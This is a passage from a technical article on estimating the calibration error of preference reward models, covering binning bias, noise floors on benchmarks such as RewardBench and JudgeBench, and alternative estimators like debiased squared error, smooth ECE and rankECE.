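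An overconfident model predicts probabilities that are too high in the right half and too low in the left half, so the sign of a gap means something different in each half. Over the whole symmetrised set, the average of predicted probability minus label is 0 however overconfident the model is. The average signed gap must therefore be computed with the confidence method or from the right half alone.

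Reliability diagrams can also show that an author used chosen-first data without correcting for the order. If the program compared the chosen response's win probability with the label, every point would be at a height of 1. If it compared that probability with correctness, the points would jump from 0 to 1 at a probability of 0.5.

### A published example of fixed order

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train reward models for simulated robots on comparisons between short sequences of movement. In their data, the second sequence is always preferred, so every label is 1. They divide predicted probabilities from 0 to 1 into ten bins, but their reliability diagrams cover only half of that range, which they attribute to the constant label.

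A constant label doesn't explain this, because the preferred sequence has a win probability below 0.5 whenever the model ranks a pair wrongly. Zhou and Biyik also deliberately generated noisy labels, so roughly 5% to 15% of the labels in each task favour the sequence with the lower simulated reward. Even a model that used the true rewards would give those preferred sequences a probability below 0.5, which would put the pairs in the left half of the diagram.

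The confidence method, by contrast, always produces a half-range diagram. Zhou and Biyik therefore probably binned the larger of the two probabilities, in which case the fixed order didn't affect their result. But they don't state which probability they used. If they binned the preferred sequence's win probability and compared it with the constant label, their ECE is 1 minus the average of that probability and doesn't measure calibration.

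This affects one of their comparisons. On a simulated walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE of the five methods they tested but the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble of neural networks. Only the ECE is in doubt, because the Brier score and the log-likelihood they use for their main results are the same in either order.

### Models that read both responses together

Everything so far assumes that the model scores each response separately, which guarantees that swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p. Some preference models read both responses in a single input, and their prediction may depend on which comes first. For these models, this antisymmetry has to be imposed or checked. The proofs in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* assume that a joint score changes sign when the responses are swapped. Thies and colleagues describe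 a ranking method that trains a separate classifier for each pair of items and sets the probability for the reverse order to 1 minus the classifier's output.

An author has to run the model on both orders to test for an order effect. If the first-listed response gets probability p in one order, filling in its counterpart in the other order as 1 − p would hide any effect. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The first-listed response then receives 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the model favours a response more when it comes first.

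If raters prefer A 70% of the time, the predictions for the two orders, 0.6 and 0.8, are each off by 0.1, although their average is correct. An ECE calculated from both runs would be 0.1, but it wouldn't show whether order or wrongly sized margins caused the error. Order effects in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. The average absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities that the model gives each response when it comes first measures the order effect directly and needs no labels. In this example, the difference is 0.2. Averaging A's probabilities over the two orders removes the effect but requires running the model twice. The ECE of the averaged predictions then measures their calibration without the order effect.

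## How much of a measured error comes from the estimator itself?

Binned ECE underestimates the true ECE when errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, and overestimates it when chance variation in the labels creates gaps unrelated to the model. Using more bins reduces the underestimation but increases the overestimation.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.82 on half of its pairs and 0.88 on the other half, and ranks 88% of the first half correctly and 82% of the second. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.06 in both halves, so its true ECE is 0.06. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 would contain all the pairs, and its mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, so the binned ECE would be 0. Collecting more pairs wouldn't change this, but splitting the bin at 0.85 would give the correct value of 0.06.

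Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning never makes the measured error larger than the true error. This is because the gap in a bin is the absolute value of an average error, which never exceeds the average of the absolute errors. For any choice of bins and any model whose probabilities vary continuously, they also construct data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The model's probability is too low for half of each bin and too high for the other half, so the errors cancel when averaged.

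Real reward models are unlikely to be this erratic. Errors cancel only if they change sign within a bin, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that binning doesn't change the ECE otherwise. Reward model B from the first section, whose margins are all twice the right size, is overconfident at every confidence level, so even a single bin would give its true ECE. Cancellation is a greater risk for a model that is underconfident on close pairs and overconfident on lopsided ones. The "mixed" model in the table of signed gaps has an ECE of 0.06 with five bins and 0 with one.

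Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden error in an image classifier they had already recalibrated. They chose equal-mass bins on 5,000 images and measured the error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, but the researchers found the same pattern with average absolute gaps. Part of such a rise can be noise, which also grows with the number of bins.

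Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt an earlier proof in which ECE is the average squared gap. They show that for any estimator and any test set size, some data will make the average estimate wrong by about c(1 − c)/2 or more, where c is any probability in the interior of the model's range. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. This happens because a model rarely gives two pairs exactly the same probability, so the labels can't rule out large swings in accuracy between neighbouring probabilities. Every estimate of ECE therefore assumes that pairs with similar confidence have similar accuracy.

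### Deriving the noise floor

Chance, by contrast, raises binned ECE. A calibrated model expected to rank 30 of 40 pairs correctly will often get 27 or 33. Either result produces a gap of 0.075, and ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, call the resulting minimum a "noise floor". They weight bins by width, but the same reasoning applies to the usual weighting by number of pairs.

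The signed gap in bin b, accuracy minus mean confidence, is the average of (outcome − p) over the bin's n_b pairs, where p is the model's confidence on a pair and the outcome is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if not. For a calibrated model, each difference has mean 0 and variance p(1 − p). If the pairs are also independent, the signed gap has variance v_b/n_b and standard deviation √(v_b/n_b), where v_b is the mean of p(1 − p) in the bin.

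With enough pairs in the bin, the signed gap roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying by the bin's share of the pairs, n_b/n, and adding up the bins gives

noise floor ≈ √(2/π) × Σ √(n_b v_b) / n

The next table applies this to the earlier example of 200 pairs in five equally filled bins. It treats every pair as having the mean confidence of its bin.

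| Confidence bin | p(1 − p) | Standard deviation of the gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.2475 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.2275 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.1875 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.1275 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.0475 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

The average of the last column is 0.050, so a perfectly calibrated model would have a binned ECE of about 0.05. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, falling to 0.022 for 1,000 pairs and 0.013 for 3,000.

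The model in the example had an ECE of 0.09. On 200 such pairs, a calibrated model's ECE would average around 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.017, and would reach 0.09 only 2–3% of the time. The model is therefore probably miscalibrated, but its true calibration error is likely to be below 0.09.

Subtracting the floor, which would leave 0.04, corrects too much because noise mostly inflates bins whose true gap is close to 0. Where the true gap is 0.15, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average hardly changes. If the true gap in every bin were three quarters of the observed gap, the ECE without noise would be 0.0675, and the average measurement on 200 pairs would be 0.09. A true value near 0.07 therefore fits the measurement better than 0.04 or 0.09. Corrected estimators try to make this kind of adjustment automatically.

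### How the number of bins changes the floor

When the bins hold equal numbers of pairs, the floor is proportional to √(B/n), where B is the number of bins that contain pairs. Quadrupling the number of bins therefore doubles the floor.

| Occupied bins | 200 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
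| 20 | 0.099 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.014 |

With 20 bins and 200 pairs, a calibrated model would on average get a higher ECE than the 0.09 that the miscalibrated model got with five bins.

Only occupied bins contribute to the floor. A confidence is at least 0.5, so it can fall into only eight of 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1. Equal-mass binning fills all 15, which raises the floor by more than a third. With mirrored bins, the symmetrised set that *RewardUQ* uses has the same floor as the confidence method. Keeping each pair in one random order instead multiplies the floor by about 1.4, to 0.071 for 200 pairs.

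A larger test set doesn't lower the floor if the bins become narrower at the same rate. With ten pairs in every bin, the floor is about 0.10 whether there are 200 pairs or 200,000. With one pair per bin, the average absolute gap between confidence and outcome is 2p(1 − p) at confidence p, so a calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 has a binned ECE of about 0.33. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove more generally that a calibrated model's binned error never approaches 0 if bins keep narrowing while the number of pairs per bin stays bounded. They warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not. An ECE published without its bins is hard to interpret because readers can't work out its floor.

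### Confident models have a lower floor

The floor also depends on the model's confidence, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0.0475 at 0.95. If a calibrated model has a confidence near 0.95 on all 1,000 test pairs, they all fall in one bin and the floor is 0.80 × √(0.0475/1000), or about 0.006. If its confidence is instead spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the floor is 0.022.

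The spread-out model has the higher floor partly because its outcomes vary more and partly because it fills five bins instead of one. Using five equal-mass bins would remove only the second difference and raise the confident model's floor to 0.012.

Comparing raw ECE values can therefore make the worse-calibrated model look better. If the confident model were correct on 93.5% of the pairs instead of 95%, its measured ECE would average about 0.015, still below the 0.022 of the perfectly calibrated model. Vaicenavicius and colleagues propose a simulation test that can correct this mistake, because it compares each model with calibrated models that have the same confidences. They describe a case in which the test rejects calibration for the model with the lower ECE but not for the one with the higher ECE.

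The advantage is small, and it matters mainly when well-calibrated models are compared on a few thousand pairs or fewer. A model that is 95% confident and 70% accurate will have an ECE of about 0.25 on any reasonably large test set. But differences in the floor could contribute to patterns across many models, such as the one Thies and colleagues observed, in which well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. A calibrated model that is right more often must also be more confident, which lowers its floor. Some association between accuracy and low measured ECE would therefore appear even if all the models were equally well calibrated.

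### Floors on reward-model benchmarks

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four categories. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, and each of its pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer to the same hard question, both sampled from one language model. The table gives the floor for each benchmark, assuming independent pairs and confidence spread evenly over five bins.

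| Test set | Pairs | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all four categories | 2,985 | 0.013 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 1,431 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench, safety | 740 | 0.026 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 456 | 0.033 |
| RewardBench, chat | 358 | 0.037 |
| JudgeBench, all four categories | 350 | 0.038 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 154 | 0.057 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 98 | 0.071 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 56 | 0.095 |
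| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | 0.11 |

*RM-R1* (2025) lists the RewardBench counts for safety and reasoning the other way round. The RewardBench categories contain smaller subsets of 28 to 447 pairs, and the floor for 28 pairs is about 0.13. Older test sets are much larger. Lambert and colleagues list 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 9,000 from OpenAI's summarisation data, which give floors of 0.009 and 0.007. A second version of JudgeBench, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also uses, adds 270 pairs, and combining it with the first lowers the floor from 0.038 to 0.028.

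A calibrated model with evenly spread confidence would be 75% accurate, which is too high for some of these test sets. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. A calibrated model with that accuracy would have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 on most pairs. If all 350 pairs fell in that bin, the model's floor would be 0.021 instead of 0.038. Putting a model's actual confidences into the formula gives a better figure.

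*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ten-bin ECEs of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% for three models on RewardBench. With ten occupied bins and 2,985 pairs, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 1.8%, so noise can't explain either the errors or the differences between them. The comparison is approximate because the paper groups ratings into three quality levels instead of using margins. On the 42 coding pairs of JudgeBench, an ECE of 10.6% would be no evidence of miscalibration.

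### When pairs share a prompt

Newer benchmarks have several pairs per prompt, which makes their floor harder to calculate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has three pairs for most of its 1,865 prompts. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles, from concise to long and formatted. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one yields nine pairs per prompt.

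Pairs from one prompt share responses, so they aren't independent. If they always fell in the same bin and succeeded or failed together, they would provide only as much evidence as a single pair. The actual floor usually lies between that case and the one where the pairs are independent and each counts in full.

| Test set | Prompts | Pairs | Floor if pairs are independent | Floor with one pair per prompt |
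|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 475 | 1,425 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | 480 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 529 | 4,761 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 129 | 1,161 | 0.021 | 0.062 |

The difference is greatest when there are many responses per prompt. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a benchmark, PPE Correctness, with 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, that prompt yields 256 pairs, but these share only 32 scores. The floor is 0.014 with one pair per prompt, and the extra pairs may lower it much less than the same number of independent pairs would.

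### Simulations with a known true error

The formula describes calibrated models. To measure bias in miscalibrated ones, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) ran simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They specified how often a model has each level of confidence and how accurate it is at each level, and calculated the true error from these two curves. They then generated a test set of a given size and computed its binned error, typically repeating this 1,000 times. The bias is the average binned error minus the true error. To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers.

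The study measured root-mean-square gaps, which are at least as large as average absolute gaps, so its numbers don't apply directly to ECE. The estimator's bias was largest for calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew. With 200 predictions, a measured error of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed. With 5,000 predictions, the estimate for a calibrated model could still be off by 2%.

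Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated reward model some measured error. For root-mean-square gaps, this noise floor is about √(Σ v_b / n), where v_b is the variance of the outcomes in bin b and n is the number of predictions. With 15 bins and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.022 for 5,000 predictions and 0.11 for 200. True error and noise add as squares, so a true error of 0.05 would be measured as about 0.12 with 200 predictions.

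Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a calibration error must be for a test to detect it, if the test may wrongly reject only 5% of calibrated models. Detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. By this standard, RewardBench is too small to detect a 2% error, and a test on JudgeBench could miss a 10% error.

Reward-model developers who expect errors in one direction can detect them more easily by averaging the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which lets noise cancel across all pairs. If a model is overconfident by 0.02 at every confidence level and its confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, about 3,300 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence at the 5% significance level.

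In the simulations, the number of bins that minimised bias grew with the sample size. Too few bins hid calibration errors and too many added noise, so the estimate could be too low or too high. Calibrated models have no such errors, and their bias was lowest with four or fewer bins. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins, which put most predictions from highly confident classifiers in the top bin.

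The bias can also affect which method is chosen to correct a classifier's probabilities. Roelofs and colleagues used the standard 15-bin estimate to choose among three such methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the best method, according to the fitted curves, for only three classifiers.

### How many bins does theory recommend?

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive upper bounds on both biases. For B equal-width bins between 0 and 1 and n test examples, the bounds are

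bias from binning ≤ (1 + L) / B

bias from noise ≤ √(2B log 2 / n)

L limits how steeply the true frequency can change with the predicted probability. If L is 2, the true frequency changes by at most 0.02 when the predicted probability changes by 0.01. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when the number of bins is proportional to the cube root of n, and the bound on the bias then shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of n. Eight times as much data therefore justifies twice as many bins and halves the bound. Someone who uses five occupied bins for 200 pairs would use eight or nine for 1,000 and about twelve for 3,000.

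Because the bounds have to cover the worst case, they are more useful for scaling the number of bins with sample size than for choosing a starting number. With L = 1, the value for a calibrated model, they give an optimum of about 23 bins for 1,000 examples but still allow a total bias of 0.27. The noise floor for 23 equally filled bins is only about 0.05.

Their smoothness assumption also fails for a simple kind of overconfidence. If all of a reward model's margins are twice the right size, the true frequency changes ever more steeply as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, so no finite L is large enough. This does little harm in practice because the model's errors don't cancel within confidence bins. For such a model, using fewer bins than the cube-root rule recommends would give a more accurate ECE.

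Futami and Fujisawa obtain a looser upper bound on bias for equal-mass bins, whose boundaries depend on the test data, but Roelofs and colleagues found these bins less biased in simulations. The results are compatible because a binning method with a looser upper bound can still have lower bias on realistic data.

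## Which estimators reduce the bias?

A sensible number of bins limits the noise in binned ECE but does not remove it. Other estimators subtract the noise, choose the number of bins from the data, or do without bins. All of them use each pair's residual, y − c, where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if not. The residual combines the true gap between accuracy and confidence with the chance variation of a single label, and a good estimator separates the gap from that variation.

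### Subtracting the noise in each bin

Noise is easiest to remove from squared gaps. On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the bin's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator from meteorology that subtracts an estimate of this variance:

debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / n) × [(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)]

The table applies it to the earlier example of 200 pairs in five bins.

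| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Squared gap | Estimated variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.0063 | −0.0063 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | −0.0037 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.0100 | 0.0058 | 0.0042 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0.0054 | 0.0171 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.0041 | 0.0184 |
| Average | | 0.0115 | 0.0056 | 0.0059 |

The correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.107 to 0.077. Some entries are negative even though they estimate a squared quantity, and replacing them with 0 would bring the bias back. For a calibrated model, the total varies around 0 and is often negative.

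The correction matters most with many bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected estimator needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to its square root. The debiased estimator needs fewer because the noise left in each bin after the subtraction can be positive or negative, so much of it cancels in the sum. Kumar and colleagues also tested both estimators on a recalibrated image classifier by drawing samples from 7,000 test images and comparing each estimate with the error on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or 100 bins instead of 10.

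The estimator corrects only the binned error, so errors that cancel inside a bin stay hidden. It also fails for a bin with one pair, because n_b − 1 is 0. Equal-mass bins avoid this. For ECE, which averages absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments but has no proven guarantee.

### Letting the data set the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotonic sweep, which splits the pairs into two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It then returns to the previous number of bins and computes the usual binned error. In a small test set, chance soon produces a fall, so the sweep stops at a few bins, where noise is low. Larger test sets allow more bins.

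The method assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training on log loss should produce this pattern given unlimited data. They attribute observed falls to small samples or to differences between the training and test data, and then assume that such differences are negligible. That assumption is fair for image classifiers tested on held-out images from the same collection, but reward-model benchmarks often contain prompts and responses unlike the training data.

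When the assumption fails, the sweep can miss the error completely. For example, the earlier model is 88% accurate at a confidence of 0.82 and 82% accurate at 0.88. Two bins would show accuracy falling, so the sweep would go back to a single bin and report an error of 0, although the true ECE is 0.06.

In simulations based on ten real image classifiers, the sweep's bias was about 30% smaller on average than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. Choosing a recalibration method by the sweep's estimates also gave the best method for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard estimate. But the debiased estimator had lower bias than the sweep on perfectly calibrated models. A third method, based on kernel density estimation, had the lowest bias on calibrated models and by far the highest on realistic ones, so low bias on calibrated models is weak evidence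 of low bias on realistic ones.

### Smoothing instead of binning

True ECE can change abruptly when the model hardly changes. Suppose a reward model has a confidence of 0.75 on every pair and is correct on 75% of them, so its ECE is 0. A tiny change in the scores could move the correct pairs to 0.7501 and the wrong ones to 0.7499. Accuracy would then be 100% at the higher confidence and 0% at the lower one, and the ECE would jump to 0.375.

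Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid such jumps by spreading each residual over nearby confidences with a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel:

smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, c_i)(y_i − c_i)| dt

The integral runs over t from 0 to 1, and K is a normal curve of width σ centred on the pair's confidence, with any part beyond 0 or 1 reflected back into that range. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their confidences differ by much less than σ. In the example above, smooth ECE would rise only from 0 to about 0.005.

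Smooth ECE falls as the kernel width σ grows, because a wider kernel cancels more of the residuals. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ that equals the resulting error. Only one value does, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a binary search finds it efficiently, so the user has no setting to choose. The review also points out that another metric has the same name but smooths the labels instead of the residuals, with a fixed width of 0.01.

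With unlimited data, smooth ECE never exceeds true ECE and is 0 for a calibrated model. It also gives an upper bound on the model's distance from calibration. If smooth ECE is 0.1, some random adjustment of the probabilities, by at most 0.2 on average, would make them perfectly calibrated. The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker, since smooth ECE can also be 0.1 when an average adjustment of about 0.01 would be enough.

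Noise still inflates smooth ECE. By the same normal approximation as for the noise floor, a calibrated model with confidence spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 would have a smooth ECE of roughly 0.04 on 200 pairs and 0.017 on 3,000, compared with floors of 0.050 and 0.013 for binned ECE with five bins. Smooth ECE therefore helps on small test sets but not on larger ones, because its kernel narrows as the measured error shrinks. In the 200-pair example, it equals the binned ECE of 0.09 if each pair has its bin's mean confidence, because no gaps have opposite signs that would cancel.

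For reward models, smooth ECE should use confidences rather than a symmetrised set. A model that is always 0.51 confident but correct on 80% of pairs has a smooth ECE of 0.29. On a symmetrised set, its residuals at 0.51 and 0.49 would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.05.

Błasiok and Nakkiran also draw a smoothed reliability diagram, with bootstrap intervals. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) cut its test data to 5,000 points for this diagram because of memory limits. Most reward-model benchmarks are smaller than that. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths on the log-odds scale instead. For a reward model, this means smoothing the margins, so predicted probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 count as further apart than 0.51 and 0.52.

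### Multiplying residuals from different pairs

The square of one residual always contains noise, because a label of 0 or 1 never equals a confidence of 0.75. If the labels are independent, the noise in the product of two residuals from different pairs averages to 0, leaving the product of the two true gaps.

Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, build the kernel calibration error on this fact. For a single confidence per pair, its square is

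E [(y − c)(y′ − c′) k(c, c′)]

where the primes denote a second, independent pair and k is a weight that shrinks as the two confidences move apart. Averaging over all combinations of two different pairs gives an unbiased estimate without any bins. With a suitable kernel, such as a normal curve, the true value is 0 only if the model is calibrated.

However, the number means little by itself because it changes with the shape and width of the kernel. Widmann and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a test statistic and show how to turn it into a p-value, the probability that a calibrated model would score at least as high. They give bounds on the p-value that hold for any data but are usually loose, as well as more useful approximations.

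Computing time grows with the square of the number of pairs. A faster version multiplies only the first pair by the second, the third by the fourth and so on, which discards most of the information. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) adds other fast estimators. Speed is rarely a concern for reward models. In a comparison by Chatterjee and Barber, the full test took about 0.06 seconds on 500 predictions, so 3,000 pairs should take about two seconds.

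### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber multiply only neighbours. Their estimator, rankECE, sorts the pairs by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one, and divides the sum by the number of pairs:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1}), for i from 1 to n − 1

It has no bins, kernel or other settings. Here is the calculation for six pairs:

| Confidence | Correct | Residual | Product with next residual |
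|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.225 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.600 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.080 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | |

The products add up to 0.42, so rankECE is 0.07. RankECE is measured in squared probability, so its square root, 0.26, is the root-mean-square gap. A rankECE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.10, so it is not a small error.

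Six pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the model were wrong on the fifth pair instead of the fourth, rankECE would be −0.08. But its expected value is never negative. If the pairs just below and just above two neighbours are held fixed, the two neighbours behave like independent draws from the interval in between, so the expected product of their gaps is the square of the average gap in that interval.

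The expected value also never exceeds the true squared error. If two neighbours have true gaps g and h, their product gh is at most (g² + h²)/2. Adding up this limit over all neighbours counts each squared gap at most once, so the total is no larger than the sum of the squared gaps. Any shortfall comes from gaps that differ between neighbours. If the true gap changes sign over distances shorter than the spacing between sorted confidences, neighbours have gaps of opposite sign about half the time, and rankECE is close to 0 however large the error.

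Chatterjee and Barber illustrate this with a model whose gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 in 25 cycles across its range. The true squared error is 0.04. With 2,000 predictions, the expected rankECE is at least 0.0295, whereas a ten-bin estimate would be at most 0.016 even with unlimited data. If there are far more cycles than predictions, rankECE also fails to detect the error.

They also tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 product reviews. RankECE was closer than binned estimates to the reference value, the squared error measured on 50,000 reviews, and no single rule for choosing the number of bins worked for all four models. But the binned estimates had no noise correction, and the reference value came from a debiased binned estimator, so the experiment doesn't show that rankECE is better than debiasing.

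For reward models there is reason to think it often isn't, because rankECE is much noisier than the debiased estimator. On 200 pairs with the confidences of the earlier example, a calibrated model's rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.013, compared with 0.003 for the debiased estimator with five bins. The ratio is √(n/2B), where n is the number of pairs and B is the number of bins, so it grows with the test set.

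Chatterjee and Barber's test for miscalibration divides rankECE by its standard deviation under calibration. At the 5% level on those 200 pairs, it rejects calibration only if rankECE exceeds about 0.021, equivalent to a root-mean-square gap of about 0.15. It would usually fail to detect the miscalibration in the example. In their own experiments, the test was about as powerful as the full kernel test, but the miscalibration in their main example was extreme, with the outcome occurring 24% of the time when the predicted probability was 0.90.

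Pairs that share a prompt may not be independent, and if two of them become neighbours, their product can contain noise. An easy fix is to leave out these products. When scores are rounded and confidences tie, Chatterjee and Barber order the tied pairs at random or average over all possible orders.

### Why no estimator works for every model

The previous section mentioned a proof that every estimator is badly wrong on some data, however large the test set. The proof compares two situations. In the first, a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence close to 0.75 on every pair. In the second, someone draws a billion pairs from the first situation, fixes their labels, and samples the test set from that list. Each exact confidence on the list belongs to one pair with one label, so the accuracy at that confidence is either 0 or 1. The true squared calibration error in this second situation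 is about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19.

A test set of 3,000 pairs has less than a 0.5% chance of containing any item on the list twice. Without repeats, the data look the same in both situations, so any estimator must give nearly the same average answer in both and be wrong by at least 0.09 in one of them. The same holds for a larger test set if the list is long enough.

Avoiding this result requires assuming that accuracy changes regularly with confidence. One option is to limit the slope. If the gap can change by at most L times any change in probability, averaging within B equal-width bins between 0 and 1 lowers the squared error by at most L²/(4B²). Chatterjee and Barber assume only a limit on total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls in the gap from the lowest confidence to the highest. The expected shortfall of rankECE is then at most (total variation + 1)/n.

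A limit on total variation suits reward models better than a limit on slope because it allows steep sections and sudden jumps. When all margins are twice the right size, the gap rises from 0 at a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.15 near 0.9, then falls back to 0 at a confidence of 1. The gap's slope is unbounded, as the previous section noted, but its total variation is only about 0.30. With 1,000 pairs, the expected rankECE would fall short of the true squared error by at most 0.0013. The true squared error would be about 0.011 if the confidences were spread evenly.

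More generally, if accuracy never falls as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, the total variation of the gap is at most 1.5. Some falls would matter little. A reward model that overrates long responses might be less accurate at its highest confidences, but that would add only one bend to the curve rather than thousands. Pairs with almost the same margin usually come from unrelated prompts, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to swing between confidences of 0.750 and 0.751. Kumar and colleagues correctly object that no one can verify such assumptions in practice, but for reward models, assuming few large swings is much easier to defend than the billion-item list.

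### Simulating a calibrated model

The simplest check is a variant of the test that Vaicenavicius and colleagues propose for a whole reliability diagram. It keeps the model's confidences fixed instead of drawing new ones in every round, needs no formula for the noise, and works with any estimator:

1. Compute the binned ECE of the reward model as usual.
2. Keep every confidence, but replace each outcome with a random one that is correct with probability equal to the confidence.
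3. Compute the binned ECE of the simulated outcomes, using the same bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the observed one.

For the example of 200 pairs, the result is the 2–3% given earlier. The average simulated ECE is the model's own noise floor.

A test that compares a model's estimated calibration error with values simulated as if the model were calibrated is valid even when the estimator is biased, because the bias is the same in both if the model is calibrated. If the labels are independent, the test wrongly rejects at most about 5% of calibrated models at the 5% level.

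When labels come from rankings, one way to simulate a whole ranking is to add an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution to each response's score and sort the responses by the totals. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so each pair keeps the win probability implied by its margin. The simulated labels then depend on one another as labels from a ranking do.

### Choosing an estimator

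The debiased estimator with equal-mass bins is the best default for reporting the size of the calibration error when a reward model may be close to calibrated. Its square root is in units of probability, though it measures the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. The sweep is a good alternative when the model is clearly miscalibrated and accuracy rises with confidence. Ordinary binned ECE is still worth reporting for comparison with earlier work, along with the binning scheme and the simulated noise floor.

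Comparisons between models should use the debiased squared error, computed on the same pairs with the same number of bins, because the noise in ordinary ECE depends on how confident each model is. Bootstrapping whole prompts shows how much the difference between two models varies. It doesn't suit rankECE, because drawing with replacement creates copies of the same pair. These copies become neighbours, and the product of their residuals is a noisy squared residual.

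The simulation test with a few bins is a good first check for any miscalibration because it is sensitive to broad overconfidence or underconfidence. RankECE and the kernel calibration error can also find errors that change sign within a bin, but rankECE needs several thousand pairs to detect moderate ones. With 3,000 pairs and evenly spread confidence, the rankECE test detects miscalibration only if its estimate is equivalent to a root-mean-square gap of at least about 0.07.

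## What can a low calibration error hide?

A useless reward model can have an ECE of 0, even when ECE is estimated perfectly, because ECE only measures whether probabilities match frequencies. It doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones, and it averages over pairs that may have little in common.

### Zero error without useful information

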